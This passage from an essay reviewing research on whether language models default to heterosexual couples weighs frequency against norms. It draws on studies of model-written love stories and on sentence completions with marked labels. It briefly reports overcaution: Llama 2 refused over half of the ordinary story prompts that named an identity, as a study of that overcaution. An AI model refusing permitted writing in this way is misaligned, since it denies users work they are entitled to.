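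This account fails to explain why some kinds of couples appear in text more often than others. Haspelmath sets that question aside, which is reasonable for a linguist, and says only that the reasons will vary from case to case. One reason may be a norm. If editors spent decades cutting same-sex couples out of novels, they are partly responsible for how rarely such couples appear in print. A model that learned from those novels would pass on the editors' norm by following frequency.

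### Why people hear "normal" as "good"

In *The Trouble with Normal*, Warner separates the statistical sense of "normal" from the evaluative one. People confuse the two when they argue that everyone should do something because most people do it. Catching a cold in winter is statistically normal, for example, but nobody urges healthy people to catch one.

One of Warner's examples is *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the 1986 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Georgia to ban oral and anal sex. Chief Justice Warren Burger noted that states had intervened against homosexual conduct "throughout the history of Western civilization", as though the age of a prohibition counted in its favour. Warner thinks its age should have made the Court more suspicious. He also points out that the Georgia law applied to heterosexual partners, yet the Court considered only "homosexual sodomy". Frequency is a poor explanation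 for that choice, because heterosexuals were the great majority of the population and so presumably committed most of the acts that the law prohibited.

Warner thinks the burden of proof in sexual ethics should fall on people who want to impose their standard on others, and he complains that it usually falls on those who depart from the standard. That usual arrangement is close to the definition of a normative default. He adds that very old norms are "hardly intended as coercion", because people take them for granted and scarcely think about them. A lack of hostile intent is therefore weak evidence that no norm exists.

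Warner also writes that almost all children grow up in families that think of every member as heterosexual. This assumption is usually right, though it was wrong for up to 23% of Americans now under 30. But Warner is concerned with the children it is wrong about, and its accuracy for other children doesn't help them. Some of them feel "a profound and nameless estrangement" and later have to tell their parents something that heterosexual children never have to tell theirs.

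Bear and Knobe's experiments in *Normality* suggest that people routinely blend the two senses. They asked 92 people about twenty quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average, another third gave the ideal, and the rest said what was normal. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount, so participants in effect thought that the average person watches more than is normal. The normal value fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, about twice as many as chance would produce. Among the exceptions, participants thought it normal for a doctor to be 18.5 minutes late, slightly more than the estimated average of 17.8, although the ideal was 4.

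These answers show a correlation, and Bear and Knobe tested for causation in a further experiment with an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar". They showed 302 people a hundred stagnars of different lengths, each graded for how well it worked. The computer chose the best length at random for each person. Some participants then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar, and others until it looked like an average one. Better grades for long stagnars led people to make the "normal" one longer but not the "average" one, which if anything became shorter. So the participants had not simply misremembered which lengths were common.

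The same thing happens with types of people. In another experiment, the most average grandmother was a 70-year-old who loves her grandchildren but sometimes gets grumpy and wants to be alone. Participants rated her less typical than a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories. Bear and Knobe conclude that even people's idea of a typical example includes some idea of a good one.

Stagnar lengths lie on a scale, so a "normal" length can sit between the average and the ideal, but there is nothing halfway between two brides and a bride and groom. If the result carries over to couples, it should affect how normal each kind of couple seems. Someone who thinks both kinds equally good would judge by frequency alone, while someone who thinks a husband and wife are better would find two husbands less normal than their rarity warrants.

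The result also weakens the defence that a model merely reflects the average. Cowles and Knobe argue in *The average isn't normal* that scientists are so used to comparing things with the average that they don't see why the habit needs explaining, although research on how people ordinarily make sense of the world suggests that it does. Most of the people who wrote a model's training text were not doing statistics, so when they called a family "normal", they probably meant more than "common". A model that learned from them may have learned the same mixed meaning.

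### Do models drift toward the ideal?

There is some evidence that a language model's default can reflect what is presented as good as well as what is common. A 2024 experiment by Sivaprasad and colleagues used an invented hobby, glubbing, with weekly totals that averaged about 45 hours. GPT-4's first number averaged 46.7 hours when the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave longer hours better grades, and 36.5 when it described glubbing as harmful and gave longer hours worse grades. The number did not shift significantly when the researchers left the grades out or assigned them at random.

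The pull was less than 2 hours upward but more than 8 downward. In a further run at temperature zero, the two numbers were only 47 and 42.

Their evidence from real quantities is weaker. The main text gives GPT-4's sample for hours of television as 2.5, between its average and its ideal, but the appendix gives it as 3.5, the same as the average, which would mean no shift toward the ideal. Most of the other samples in the appendix are exactly 3, for both lies told in a week and minutes spent on social media in a day, so the answers seem to have had little to do with the questions.

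Sivaprasad and colleagues also repeated the test with grandmothers and seven other categories. GPT-4 rated how average, how ideal and how typical each example was, and the "typical" rating fell on the ideal side of the average for 39 of 46 examples. This result isn't decisive, because in six of the eight categories the mean "typical" rating was higher than both the "average" and "ideal" means. GPT-4 may have rated typicality generously, especially since one of the three questions behind this rating was whether the case was a "good example". The "ideal" ratings were mostly higher than the "average" ratings, so generous typicality ratings would usually fall on the ideal side.

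Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) extended the work well beyond GPT-4 in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. They collected an average, an ideal and a sample for each of 500 concepts in ten domains. The study's web page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that samples drifted toward the ideal across 15 models, and that the drift grew with model size and instruction tuning. In one example, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated patients' recovery times. Its estimates were shorter than its own average more often than chance would explain, in line with its ideal of a quick recovery.

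The study is broad enough that the drift is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. We can't infer from it which way the drift would go for couples, because the direction depends on what the model treats as ideal, which can differ from what people consider ideal. In the 2024 experiment on real quantities, the size of GPT-4's shift was practically uncorrelated with the shift in human answers to the same questions (−0.02).

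### A worked example

The difference between frequency and norm is easiest to see when a reader has to judge evidence. Suppose someone reading a novel sees two characters talking and wonders whether they are lovers. In this invented example, 40% of the man-and-woman pairs who talk to each other in novels are lovers, compared with 4% of the same-sex pairs. Then one character takes the other's hand across the table, which is nine times as likely between lovers as between other pairs.

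Bayes' rule tells the reader how far to change their mind. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the clue = odds before × how many times likelier the clue is between lovers

For the man and woman, the odds start at 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 6, a probability of 86%. For the two women, the odds start at 0.04 / 0.96, or about 0.042. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 0.375, a probability of 27%. So the same gesture leads the reader to conclude that the man and woman are probably lovers and that the two women probably are not. Given these numbers, that inference is correct, even though it may look like prejudice.

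Now suppose the scene ends with a long kiss, which is 200 times as likely between lovers as between people who aren't, and this is the reader's only clue. The odds that the two women are lovers rise to 8.3 to 1, a probability of 89%, compared with 99% for the man and woman. The gap shrinks from almost 60 percentage points to 10 because strong evidence outweighs the difference in starting probabilities.

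The example also shows exactly what "extra evidence beyond what frequency explains" means. The starting odds for the man and woman are 16 times those for the two women, so a reader guided only by frequency needs evidence 16 times as strong to be equally sure about the women. If a reader needs evidence 100 times as strong, frequency does not explain the remaining factor of 6.25.

A reader guided by a norm may start from the same 4% but give clues less weight when both characters are women. They might think that the hand-holding is just friendship and that the kiss was probably a joke. One way to write this is:

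log(odds after) = log(odds before) + w × log(how many times likelier the clue is)

For a reader guided by frequency, w is 1 for every couple. If w is 0.5 for same-sex pairs, the kiss raises the probability for the two women to only 37%, instead of the 89% it should reach. If w is 0, the probability stays at 4% after the kiss and would stay there after the wedding.

A single answer is not enough to distinguish these readers, so it is more informative to track how their judgements change as the evidence gets stronger. Someone who gives clues their full weight but believes that only 0.4% of same-sex pairs in novels are lovers would reach 45% after the kiss, not far from the 37% of the reader with the norm. The gap widens with stronger evidence. If a passage is 10,000 times as likely between lovers as between non-lovers, the first reader reaches 98% and the second only 81%.

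If women who are friends hold hands more often than men and women who are friends, then holding hands is weaker evidence of romance between two women, and a reader who gives it less weight for that reason is not following a norm. This problem matters much less for explicit statements, since "my wife" means about the same thing whoever says it.

A norm can also affect what people say without affecting what they believe. Two readers may both be 89% sure that the women are lovers, but one may still call them "close friends" in a summary because wrongly calling them lovers would be more embarrassing than wrongly calling them friends. If that reader would call a man and a woman lovers at 86% certainty, they are applying a higher standard of proof to the women.

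### What each account predicts

Frequency and a norm predict much the same thing for a story request that leaves the couple open. For each of the five signs they come apart somewhere:

| Sign | If only frequency is at work | If a norm is also at work |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | The model supplies a spouse of the other gender, and drops the guess as readily as any other guess that was equally likely | The model keeps the guess after evidence that would overturn other, equally likely guesses |
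| Asymmetric labels | The label goes to whichever kind of couple is rarer in that setting | "Gay" remains the label even where same-sex couples are the majority |
| Explanation | Same-sex couples get no more justification than other couples who are just as rare | Same-sex couples get a justification that other rare couples do not |
| Override | Mistakes mostly occur where the text is vague, and nearly vanish once it states the relationship | Mistakes continue after the text has stated the relationship |
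| General statements | The model generalises about couples as it does about anything else, and allows for exceptions when they matter | The model keeps to the heterosexual case even in advice meant for every couple |

The row on explanation needs care because people also remark on things that are merely rare, such as a bride and groom who share a birthday. A comment about a same-sex couple in a story may therefore just note something unusual, but defending the couple treats them as a departure from a standard.

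Frequency is a poor reason for a model to override what is written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of married women have wives and that writers mistakenly type "wife" for "husband" once in 10,000 times. When a text describes a woman as having a wife, the odds that "wife" is correct are about 300 to 1. A model that changes "wife" to "husband" therefore chooses the far less likely reading, even judged by frequency alone, though the change may be a careless error.

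Over-concentration complicates the rows on presumption and labels. If the training text calls gay characters "gay" in six cases out of ten and almost never calls straight characters "straight", a model that produces its most likely output too often might use the label "gay" nearly every time. The asymmetry would then be larger in the model's stories than in the training text, even though the model had learned no standard beyond those in that text.

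## What models write when sexual orientation is left open

Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, for a love story about a nurse 200 times, and none of the stories contained a same-sex couple. The prompt asked for one short, realistic paragraph with named characters and left the couple's genders open. The nurse was nearly always named Sarah, and the man she fell in love with was named Marcus.

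In four further conditions, Rios-Sialer wrote the first words of Claude's answer, which Anthropic's programming interface allows, and Claude continued as if it had produced them itself. One opening was "At the altar, the nurse and", and the other three added "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner". Each condition had 201 stories, including one built from the most probable token at every step.

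Three other models (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then judged every story. They answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the nurse was a man, whether the nurse was a woman, whether the story had a different-sex couple and whether it had a same-sex couple. If the story left the matter unclear, they had to answer no. Rios-Sialer averaged their verdicts:

| Opening | Nurse is a man | Nurse is a woman | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple | Average deviance |
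|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare prompt) | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 | 0.225 |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 | 0.622 |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 0.035 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 | 0.376 |

With the bare prompt, the judges disagreed much more about the nurse than about the couple. Claude Opus found a female nurse in 60% of the stories and GPT-5 in 86%. They also disagreed about the story built from the most probable tokens, in which Sarah works in intensive care and agrees to move in with Marcus. The text never calls her a nurse, and GPT-5 found no couple in it. But none of the three judges found a same-sex couple in any of the 201 stories.

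Different-sex couples account for all but about two of the stories, so the rule about unclear cases can affect very few of them. It matters more in stories that follow "their partner", almost a tenth of which count as neither different-sex nor same-sex.

### How far a story strays from the average

Rios-Sialer uses the word "structure" for any feature that a judge can score from 0 to 1, such as the presence of a same-sex couple. The structure default is the average score over every story the model might write, with each story weighted by its probability:

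⟨αᵢ⟩(x) = Σ P(y | x) × αᵢ(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible story, αᵢ(y) is the story's score on feature i, and the sum runs over all possible stories. If a model could write only three stories, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last had a same-sex couple, the default for that feature would be 0.1. The numbers in the table are estimates of these defaults from 201 stories.

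Deviance measures how far a single story lies from these averages across all n features:

∂(y | x) = √[ (1/n) × Σ (αᵢ(y) − ⟨αᵢ⟩(x))² ]

With the bare prompt, a story about a female nurse and her boyfriend has a deviance of 0.14, while one about a male nurse and his boyfriend would have a deviance of 0.93. With "his partner" in the prompt, the second story's deviance falls to 0.53 because the averages have moved towards it.

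Rios-Sialer describes these averages as a measure of normativity, but they only measure how common something is in the model's output. A story with high deviance is unusual for Claude but doesn't necessarily depart from a standard.

The average deviance in the last column falls from 0.319 with the bare prompt to 0.035 after "her partner", and Rios-Sialer concludes that "her partner" makes the stories more alike than any other opening. But most of the fall comes from the nurse, whose gender the judges often could not establish until the opening said "her". The proportion of different-sex couples barely changed, at about 99% in both conditions.

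The published averages are also too large for the formula. Given the scores in the first row, no set of stories could have an average deviance above 0.24. The most likely explanation is that the calculation left out the division by n, which would double every figure without changing the order.

### What zero in 201 rules out

If a model's true share of same-sex couples is p, the chance that 201 stories contain none is (1 − p) to the power of 201:

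| True share of same-sex couples | Chance of none in 201 stories |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 3% | 0.2% |
| 9% | about 1 in 170 million |
| 16% | less than 1 in a quadrillion |

So Claude may well write a same-sex couple once in a hundred such stories, but it almost certainly doesn't write nine. Whether that is too few depends on the reference rate. Rios-Sialer uses 16%, which combines the share of American nurses who are men (13%) with a survey in which 41.8% of male nurses and 12.0% of female nurses were lesbian, gay or bisexual:

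0.418 × 0.13 + 0.12 × 0.87 = 0.159

Rios-Sialer calls this a deliberately generous ceiling, because the nurses in the survey had chosen to take part, and also mentions Gallup's 9.3% for all American adults in 2024. Both figures are shares of people, not of couples. The lowest rough estimate for couples in the previous section was about 3%, and even at that rate, 201 stories without a same-sex couple would be very unlikely.

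Rios-Sialer also suggests a more demanding standard, that the stories would ideally be balanced across the genders and orientations the prompt leaves open. Taken literally, that means half the couples would be same-sex, which isn't true of real couples either.

Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore quite likely wrote proportionally fewer same-sex couples for this prompt than exist in the population. We don't know whether it wrote proportionally fewer than its training text contains, because that text isn't public. Love stories about nurses may be unusually conventional compared with the rest of that text.

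### When the nurse is a man

The opening "At the altar, the nurse and" alone produced six or seven same-sex couples. Adding "his partner" raised their share to about 20%, while adding "her partner" left it below 1%. Neither phrase specifies the partner's gender. Rios-Sialer infers that Claude associates male nurses with same-sex relationships.

Some of that association may be accurate, since in the survey behind the 16% figure, male nurses were 3.5 times as likely as female nurses to be lesbian, gay or bisexual. Claude's ratio is about 28 to 1, but it is very imprecise because the "1" is based on one or two stories.

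Another possibility is that Claude reuses the same characters. If the nurse's partner in its love stories is nearly always Marcus, an opening that makes the nurse a man will produce a male couple. One story seems to show this reuse. It begins with the nurse and "his partner, Marcus" exchanging rings but then names the nurse Sarah, keeping both of Claude's usual characters despite the pronoun.

Nine of the 201 stories made the nurse a woman despite the word "his". In one, the man at the altar had once come to hospital with appendicitis, and "she'd been his nurse during the recovery". The judges almost never found the reverse mistake, a male nurse after "her partner".

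These nine stories contradict the text by changing the nurse's gender. The text did not specify a same-sex relationship, since "his partner" could have been a woman, so the stories are better evidence of a fixed idea about nurses than about couples. In the stories where the nurse remained a man, he still usually married a woman.

### Forty thousand couples from 2023

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier, much larger test of five models that are now mainly of historical interest: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Between August and November 2023 they collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words, most of them about students, workers, friends or siblings. The figures for couples come from 40,000 stories written for eight prompts, such as one about "two American romantic partners who go on a date together". Each model answered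 each prompt 1,000 times.

A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 picked out the words that referred to each character, and the researchers matched these to lists of feminine, masculine and non-binary terms. Non-heterosexual couples appeared in fewer than 3% of the stories. To compare this with the population, they used a representation ratio:

representation ratio = share of the group in the stories / share of the group in the reference population

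Across the five models, the median ratio of observed couples to the number predicted by the reference rate ranged from 0.04 for two non-binary partners to 0.28 for two women.

The reference rate comes from the US Census Bureau's 2021 Household Pulse Survey, in which 88.3% of adults were straight, 3.3% gay or lesbian and 1.9% "something else". Shieh and colleagues excluded bisexual people, who can't be identified from pronouns, and people who didn't know their orientation. They rescaled the remaining shares to 94.4%, 3.5% and 2.0%, then divided the 3.5% equally between female and male couples, and the 2.0% equally among the three kinds of couple that include a non-binary person.

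The reference rate for two women is therefore 1.75%, so a ratio of 0.28 corresponds to about one story in 200. This reference rate uses a share of adults in place of a share of couples, and it leaves out bisexual women who have female partners.

A better reference rate would probably not change the conclusion. The models would match the population only if 0.5% of real couples consisted of two women, but 1.4% of adults are lesbians, according to Gallup's 2025 figures.

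Labelling errors are a more serious worry. On a test set, about 2% of the gender labels were wrong, four times the measured share of female couples. If some of those errors labelled men as women, the models wrote even fewer female couples than the ratio suggests.

Shieh and colleagues also found only twelve characters whom the stories identified as gay or transgender. In prompts where one character relies on another, ten had the dependent role and none had the dominant role. The other two were in prompts without such a relationship. In one of Claude 2.0's stories, a social worker named Elizabeth, whose own orientation is never mentioned, finds a foster home for a girl whose parents threw her out when she came out as gay.

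This looks like two of the signs derived from Warner, since only the gay character gets a label and her sexuality is the problem to be solved in the plot. However, the prompt asked for a social worker who specialises in crisis response, so any client would have had a crisis. We would need to know how often gay characters appear in stories where nothing is wrong. Shieh and colleagues say that comparatively few do, but we can't be very confident with only a dozen cases.

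### Weddings in English and Swedish

In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) studied Llama 2 in English and GPT-SW3, a model from the research centre AI Sweden, in Swedish. They inserted different people into 51 prompt templates, such as a story about somebody going shopping. Some prompts referred only to "someone" or "a person", and others named a gender, race, religion or trans identity, as in "a Muslim woman", but no prompt named a sexual orientation.

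They conclude that the models usually assume that an unspecified person is white, straight, cisgender and Christian, and that a wedding is between a man and a woman. But Llama 2 used "she" more often than "he" for people of unspecified gender, which reverses the familiar assumption that a person is a man.

The evidence for the claim about couples is weaker than the numbers of texts suggest. It comes largely from a close reading of 25 English texts, which a program had selected for their typically masculine vocabulary. Most of these described weddings and parties, and every couple was a bride and a groom. The study gives no rate. Even if all 25 texts had included a couple, a model that wrote same-sex couples 3% of the time would have produced no same-sex couples in 47% of such sets of 25.

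The reading found patterns that a count would miss. The stories described the bride's beauty but not the groom's. In another set of 25 texts, women involved with men tended to feel trapped, and some left. Devinney and colleagues call this "in a way a critique of heteronormativity". A researcher who only counted couples would group these women with the brides.

The Swedish texts are less useful here. Many were only a sentence or two long, and those about men mentioned no women. A text about a man who goes to work and comes home alone does not depict a heterosexual couple, though a reader may well presume he is straight.

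Llama 2 also refused 55.4% of the prompts that named an identity, compared with 3.9% of those about unspecified people. It refused prompts with the phrase "a white Christian" most often, at 92.2%. Devinney and colleagues suggest that because people rarely name majority groups, naming one draws attention to identity itself, which safety training had taught the model to avoid. If so, Llama 2 might also have often refused prompts about "a heterosexual bride", but they didn't test that phrase.

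### How a small minority disappears

The name Sarah is common in all three studies. It occurs 13,513 times in Shieh and colleagues' 100,000 stories about couples, friends and siblings without a power difference. Devinney and colleagues found that Sarah and John were by far the most common names even in the Swedish model's output. This is over-concentration, in which models produce a likely name far too often, rather than the effect of a social norm. Same-sex couples could disappear from the models' stories in the same way.

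Suppose a model has learned that 97% of couples are different-sex and 3% are same-sex. A simple way to represent over-concentration is to raise both shares to a power k and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

new share = 0.03ᵏ / (0.03ᵏ + 0.97ᵏ)

If k is 1, the share of same-sex couples the model writes stays at 3%. If k is 2, it falls to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.9409), or about 0.1%. The calculation doesn't depend on sexual orientation, so an option that starts at 3% in any other two-way choice would shrink just as much.

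Sampling settings can have this effect. For a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 squares their probabilities and rescales them. Devinney and colleagues used that temperature, so their settings may explain part of the sameness they observed. Rios-Sialer used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any over-concentration in the nurse stories must come from Claude's training.

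According to the research Rios-Sialer reviews, fine-tuned models show less conceptual diversity than their pretrained versions and do worse at randomness and open-ended creativity. The fine-tuning data seems to be the cause. Changing the sampling settings doesn't fix this, since a higher temperature makes text incoherent faster than it makes it original.

One plausible cause of over-concentration is that people who rate answers slightly prefer whichever story feels more familiar, even if they have nothing against same-sex couples. That preference is close to the "sense of rightness" in Berlant and Warner's definition of heteronormativity, so over-concentration and a norm may be less separate than they look in the arithmetic.

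Mild over-concentration would be enough to explain Rios-Sialer's zero, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.5%. A k of only 1.2 would lower a 3% share to 1.5%. Starting from 9%, k would have to be 1.8, and from 16%, about 2.5.

The share of male nurses in the stories gives a rough check. About 13% of American nurses are men. Squaring the shares of men and women, then rescaling them to total 100%, reduces that to 2.2%, close to the 1.7% of stories in which Claude made the nurse a man with the bare prompt. If Claude squared the share of same-sex couples in the same way, 3% would become 0.1% and even 9% would become 1%, so 201 stories without a same-sex couple would not be surprising.

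Squaring could also account for much of the gap between "his partner" and "her partner". It turns the survey's 41.8% and 12.0% into 34% and 1.8%, which raises the ratio between them from 3.5 to about 19.

This comparison has two weaknesses. It uses the share of men among real nurses instead of among nurses in the training text, and people have strong expectations about who becomes a nurse, so some of the men may be missing because of a norm about gender. The comparison still shows that the absence of same-sex couples from these stories is no more extreme than the absence of male nurses. To show a norm about orientation, a researcher would have to find that models leave out same-sex couples more than other things that are equally rare.

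### Newer models don't all lean the same way

*The Personality Trap* (2026) asked models to invent people based only on answers to a personality test. GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models made most of these people heterosexual. GPT-4o made 30% of them LGBTQ+, more than three times Gallup's estimate for American adults.

GPT-4o also made 29% of its personas non-binary. If these were largely the same personas, the result has more to do with gender than with same-sex couples. The task is also quite different from writing a story, because a persona lists sexual orientation as an attribute, next to race and religion. In a love story, the model can indicate orientation with a pronoun and may never handle it as a separate choice.

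Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked for profiles that covered politics as well as sexual orientation. GPT-4o mini made 499 of 500 people liberal when the prompt gave only a male name, and all 500 when it gave a female name, a far higher share than among Americans.

Over-concentration therefore favours whatever is most probable under the model for a given prompt, which isn't always the majority in the population. Fine-tuning can change which output is most probable. If a model gave same-sex couples a slightly higher probability than different-sex couples for some prompt, it might write same-sex couples nearly every time.

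Newer models may also leave gender out. GeekWire reports that University of Washington researchers collected nearly 24,000 story completions about animals from leading models. The animals were overwhelmingly male or "it", and almost none were female. The researchers blame guardrails meant to reduce bias. If models treat human characters similarly, a count could find fewer heterosexual couples but no more same-sex ones, because some characters' genders would be unstated.

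*Safe but scripted* tests recent models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3), but each of its ten prompts specifies the couple, with versions for two men, two women, and a man and a woman. This design is good for comparing how models portray different couples, but it can't show which couple they would choose if the prompt left that open.

### Advice for a couple that already exists

Someone who writes a love story has to choose two people and can defend a man and a woman as the most likely choice. That defence is much weaker for advice. When a user asks how to plan a wedding, the couple is real, and the model can write "you and your partner", which fits everyone and has no drawback. A model trained on many wedding guides may still be more likely to write "the bride and groom", which fits perhaps 97% of couples.

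*I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't use chatbots for advice on health and relationships. One of its questions concerns advice on a new relationship dynamic, such as queer dating or non-monogamy. The researchers included it partly to explore whether chatbots handle such relationships by "defaulting to dominant, mainstream advice".

Answers to a question like this can show what the mistake is like for the people who encounter it, but not how often it happens. A woman who has to tell a chatbot that she is marrying a woman will probably remember it, while a woman who is marrying a man won't notice that the chatbot defaulted to a male partner.

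Benchmarks can also miss such guesses. The message in *ProText* about a break-up with Emma resembles real requests for advice. But the benchmark's main error rates exclude assumptions about partners, so there is no rate for how often a model assumed that someone's partner was of the other gender.

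## What changes when an orientation is named

Open prompts show which couples a model writes when nobody specifies an orientation. A researcher who names the orientation gives up that information but can see what else in the text changes.

Suppose a model writes a hundred stories about "the cousin", a hundred about "the heterosexual cousin" and a hundred about "the gay cousin". If heterosexuality is the unmarked case, "heterosexual" should change little, because it only states what the model already presumed, while "gay" should change a good deal. Two subtractions separate the effects:

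effect of naming any orientation = result for "heterosexual" − result with no label

further effect of naming a minority orientation = result for "gay" − result for "heterosexual"

If 2% of the unlabelled stories, 10% of those labelled heterosexual and 60% of those labelled gay are mainly about sexuality, naming any orientation adds 8 percentage points and naming a minority orientation adds another 50. If the heterosexual figure were 55%, naming any orientation would account for 53 of the 58 points between the unlabelled and gay stories.

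"The heterosexual cousin" is an imperfect control because it is an odd phrase. Writers seldom specify that someone is heterosexual unless sexuality is already the subject, so a model may have learned to follow the phrase with more about sexuality, which would shrink the second difference and could hide a norm. But the oddness is also useful, because the phrase is presumably rarer in text than "the gay cousin", so a model that writes more about sexuality after "gay" can't merely be reacting to an unusual phrase.

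### The method before it reached sexual orientation

The practice of comparing marked and unmarked groups in model text owes much to Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." With five racial or ethnic groups, three genders and 90 descriptions for each combination from each model, they collected 2,700 descriptions. They then looked for words that were more typical of a marked group than of the unmarked one:

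z = (log-odds of the word in the marked group − log-odds in the unmarked group) / standard error

They kept words with a z-score above 1.96, which a word with no real difference in use between the groups would exceed about one time in forty. For a combination such as "Black woman", a word had to pass that threshold against both the white descriptions and the male ones.

None of the top words was negative, so a program that searched for insults would have missed the differences between groups. The typical words for nonbinary people included "gender", "identity", "norms" and "expectations", while those for men included "friendly" and "casually". "Resilience" appeared mostly in descriptions of Black women and other women of color.

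Cheng and colleagues decided in advance that white people and men were the unmarked groups, but their prompts named those groups too. GPT-4 wrote about "a white man" rather than a man of unstated race, and its typical words for white people included "pale" and "freckles". The method can therefore compare a named minority with a named majority, but it can't show the effect of naming itself, and the study didn't cover sexual orientation.

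### Finishing a sentence with one word

Sosto and colleagues added the missing unlabelled condition. They combined ten subjects, such as "cousin" and "employee", with ten sentence openings, such as "was hired as a" and "is seen as a", to make 100 prompts without a label. They then made another 3,000 by inserting each of 30 markers into each prompt. Twenty markers were queer, such as "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender", and ten were non-queer, such as "heterosexual" and "cisgender". Fourteen models then finished every sentence with a single word.

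The researchers scored the results in four ways. A dictionary-based tool rated the sentiment of the added word from −1 to 1. A classifier estimated how much regard, or social respect, the sentence showed for the person. Google's Perspective API gave the sentence a toxicity score, averaged over five categories such as insults and threats. The fourth measure, diversity, was the number of different words in every hundred completions. The researchers hid the marker from the scoring tools so that "gay" could not count as an insult.

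GPT-4o's answers show why one score would not have been enough. It wrote that "the classmate" had earned a living as a teacher, "the aromantic classmate" as a writer, and "the allosexual classmate" as a prostitute. "Allosexual" means able to feel sexual attraction, which describes most people. The sentiment tool scored "prostitute" at 0, the same as "teacher", but the other tools flagged it.

The results differ by type of model. In BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in blanks and were not trained as assistants, completions about queer-marked people had the lowest sentiment and mostly the highest toxicity. RoBERTa Base's most frequent word for them was "threat". Non-queer labels also raised toxicity above the unlabelled level. BERT Large's most frequent word was "prostitute" for both labelled groups, and RoBERTa Large's was "lesbian" for both. In these models, a label about gender or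 sexuality seems to have prompted sexual content whether or not it named a minority.

Differences were smaller in the open models that write text from left to right (Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1). Unlabelled people usually got the most positive regard and people with non-queer labels the most negative. Of the six models, only Gemma 3 27B had a statistically significant difference in toxicity.

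The closed models, which can't be downloaded, were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. They tended to produce more toxic text about unlabelled people than about either labelled group, possibly because they avoided toxic language more when a prompt mentioned gender or sexuality. But the differences were significant for only two of the four models, and each unlabelled average comes from just 100 sentences, so a few rude words could shift it.

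The larger closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed the most negative regard for queer-marked people, and their regard scores differed more clearly between groups than any other model's. So these two models were not harsher on unlabelled people in every respect.

When DeepSeek R1 completed a sentence about a genderqueer individual with "androgynous", however, the regard classifier rated the sentence 95% negative. A model that mentions gender when describing queer people may therefore get a bad score even if its text isn't disrespectful.

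### Five answers instead of one

A model's top answer can exaggerate a slight leaning, so Sosto and colleagues also collected five answers per prompt for 300 prompts, 100 in each group. They took the five most probable words from BERT and RoBERTa, and sampled the other models five times at their normal settings.

The top-five results looked somewhat less biased. Sentiment and regard scores were slightly flatter, and the top five often included a less biased word than the one ranked first. But the main patterns remained. Toxicity for BERT and RoBERTa fell by about 0.02 in every group, so the gaps between groups remained.

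For BERT and RoBERTa, the five-word average could also make a model look milder than it is. If a model gives "threat" a probability of 40% and four harmless words 5% each, "threat" is one fifth of the top-five list but has two thirds of the list's total probability. An average weighted by probability would better reflect what users are likely to see.

### What the averages hide

Only three of the ten non-queer markers name heterosexuality ("heterosexual", "straight" and "heteroromantic"). Most of the others concern gender, and one is "LGBT+ ally". A gay man can be cisgender and allosexual, so several of the non-queer markers could also describe him. Of the queer markers, ten name gender identities and ten name sexual or romantic orientations. Comparing the averages for the two sets therefore doesn't isolate the difference between gay and straight people.

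The results for single markers suggest that the form of the word matters. Markers containing "gender" tended to draw negative words, including "gender conforming" and "gender non-conforming", while markers containing "romantic" drew more positive ones. Markers containing "sexual", including "heterosexual", drew high scores for attacks on identity. If the models had treated heterosexuality as the unmarked case, "heterosexual" should have had the same effect as no label, but in this respect it resembled "homosexual".

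In an article for *ERCIM News*, Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink report that BERT completed a sentence about a cisgender woman with a family-related aspiration, and the same sentence about a cisgender man with a prestigious profession. Both people count as non-queer, so the non-queer average hides a gender stereotype within the control group.

The vocabulary of the completions also counts against the simple prediction. The wording used for people labelled non-queer was closer to the wording used for queer people than to that used for people with no label. On a scale from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common), the two labelled groups were 0.39 apart, while each was about 0.60 from the unlabelled group. Part of the distance from the unlabelled group may come from its small number of prompts, since a smaller sample misses more of the rare words.

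"Norm" was among the most distinctive completions for people labelled non-queer, presumably as an answer to "is seen as a". It never occurred for queer-marked or unlabelled people. Its absence from the unlabelled group means little, because each model had only 100 of those prompts, but its absence from the queer-marked group means more, because each model had 2,000. Some models openly described the majority as the standard once the prompt named it, which fits Berlant and Warner's account surprisingly well.

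### Queer tenants, straight patients and people with no label

In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) had models role-play conversations between a landlord and tenant, a doctor and patient, a supervisor and employee, a professor and student, and two friends. One person in each conversation was described as queer, cisgender or straight, or simply as "a man", "a woman" or "a person". The model played that person in some prompts and talked to them in others.

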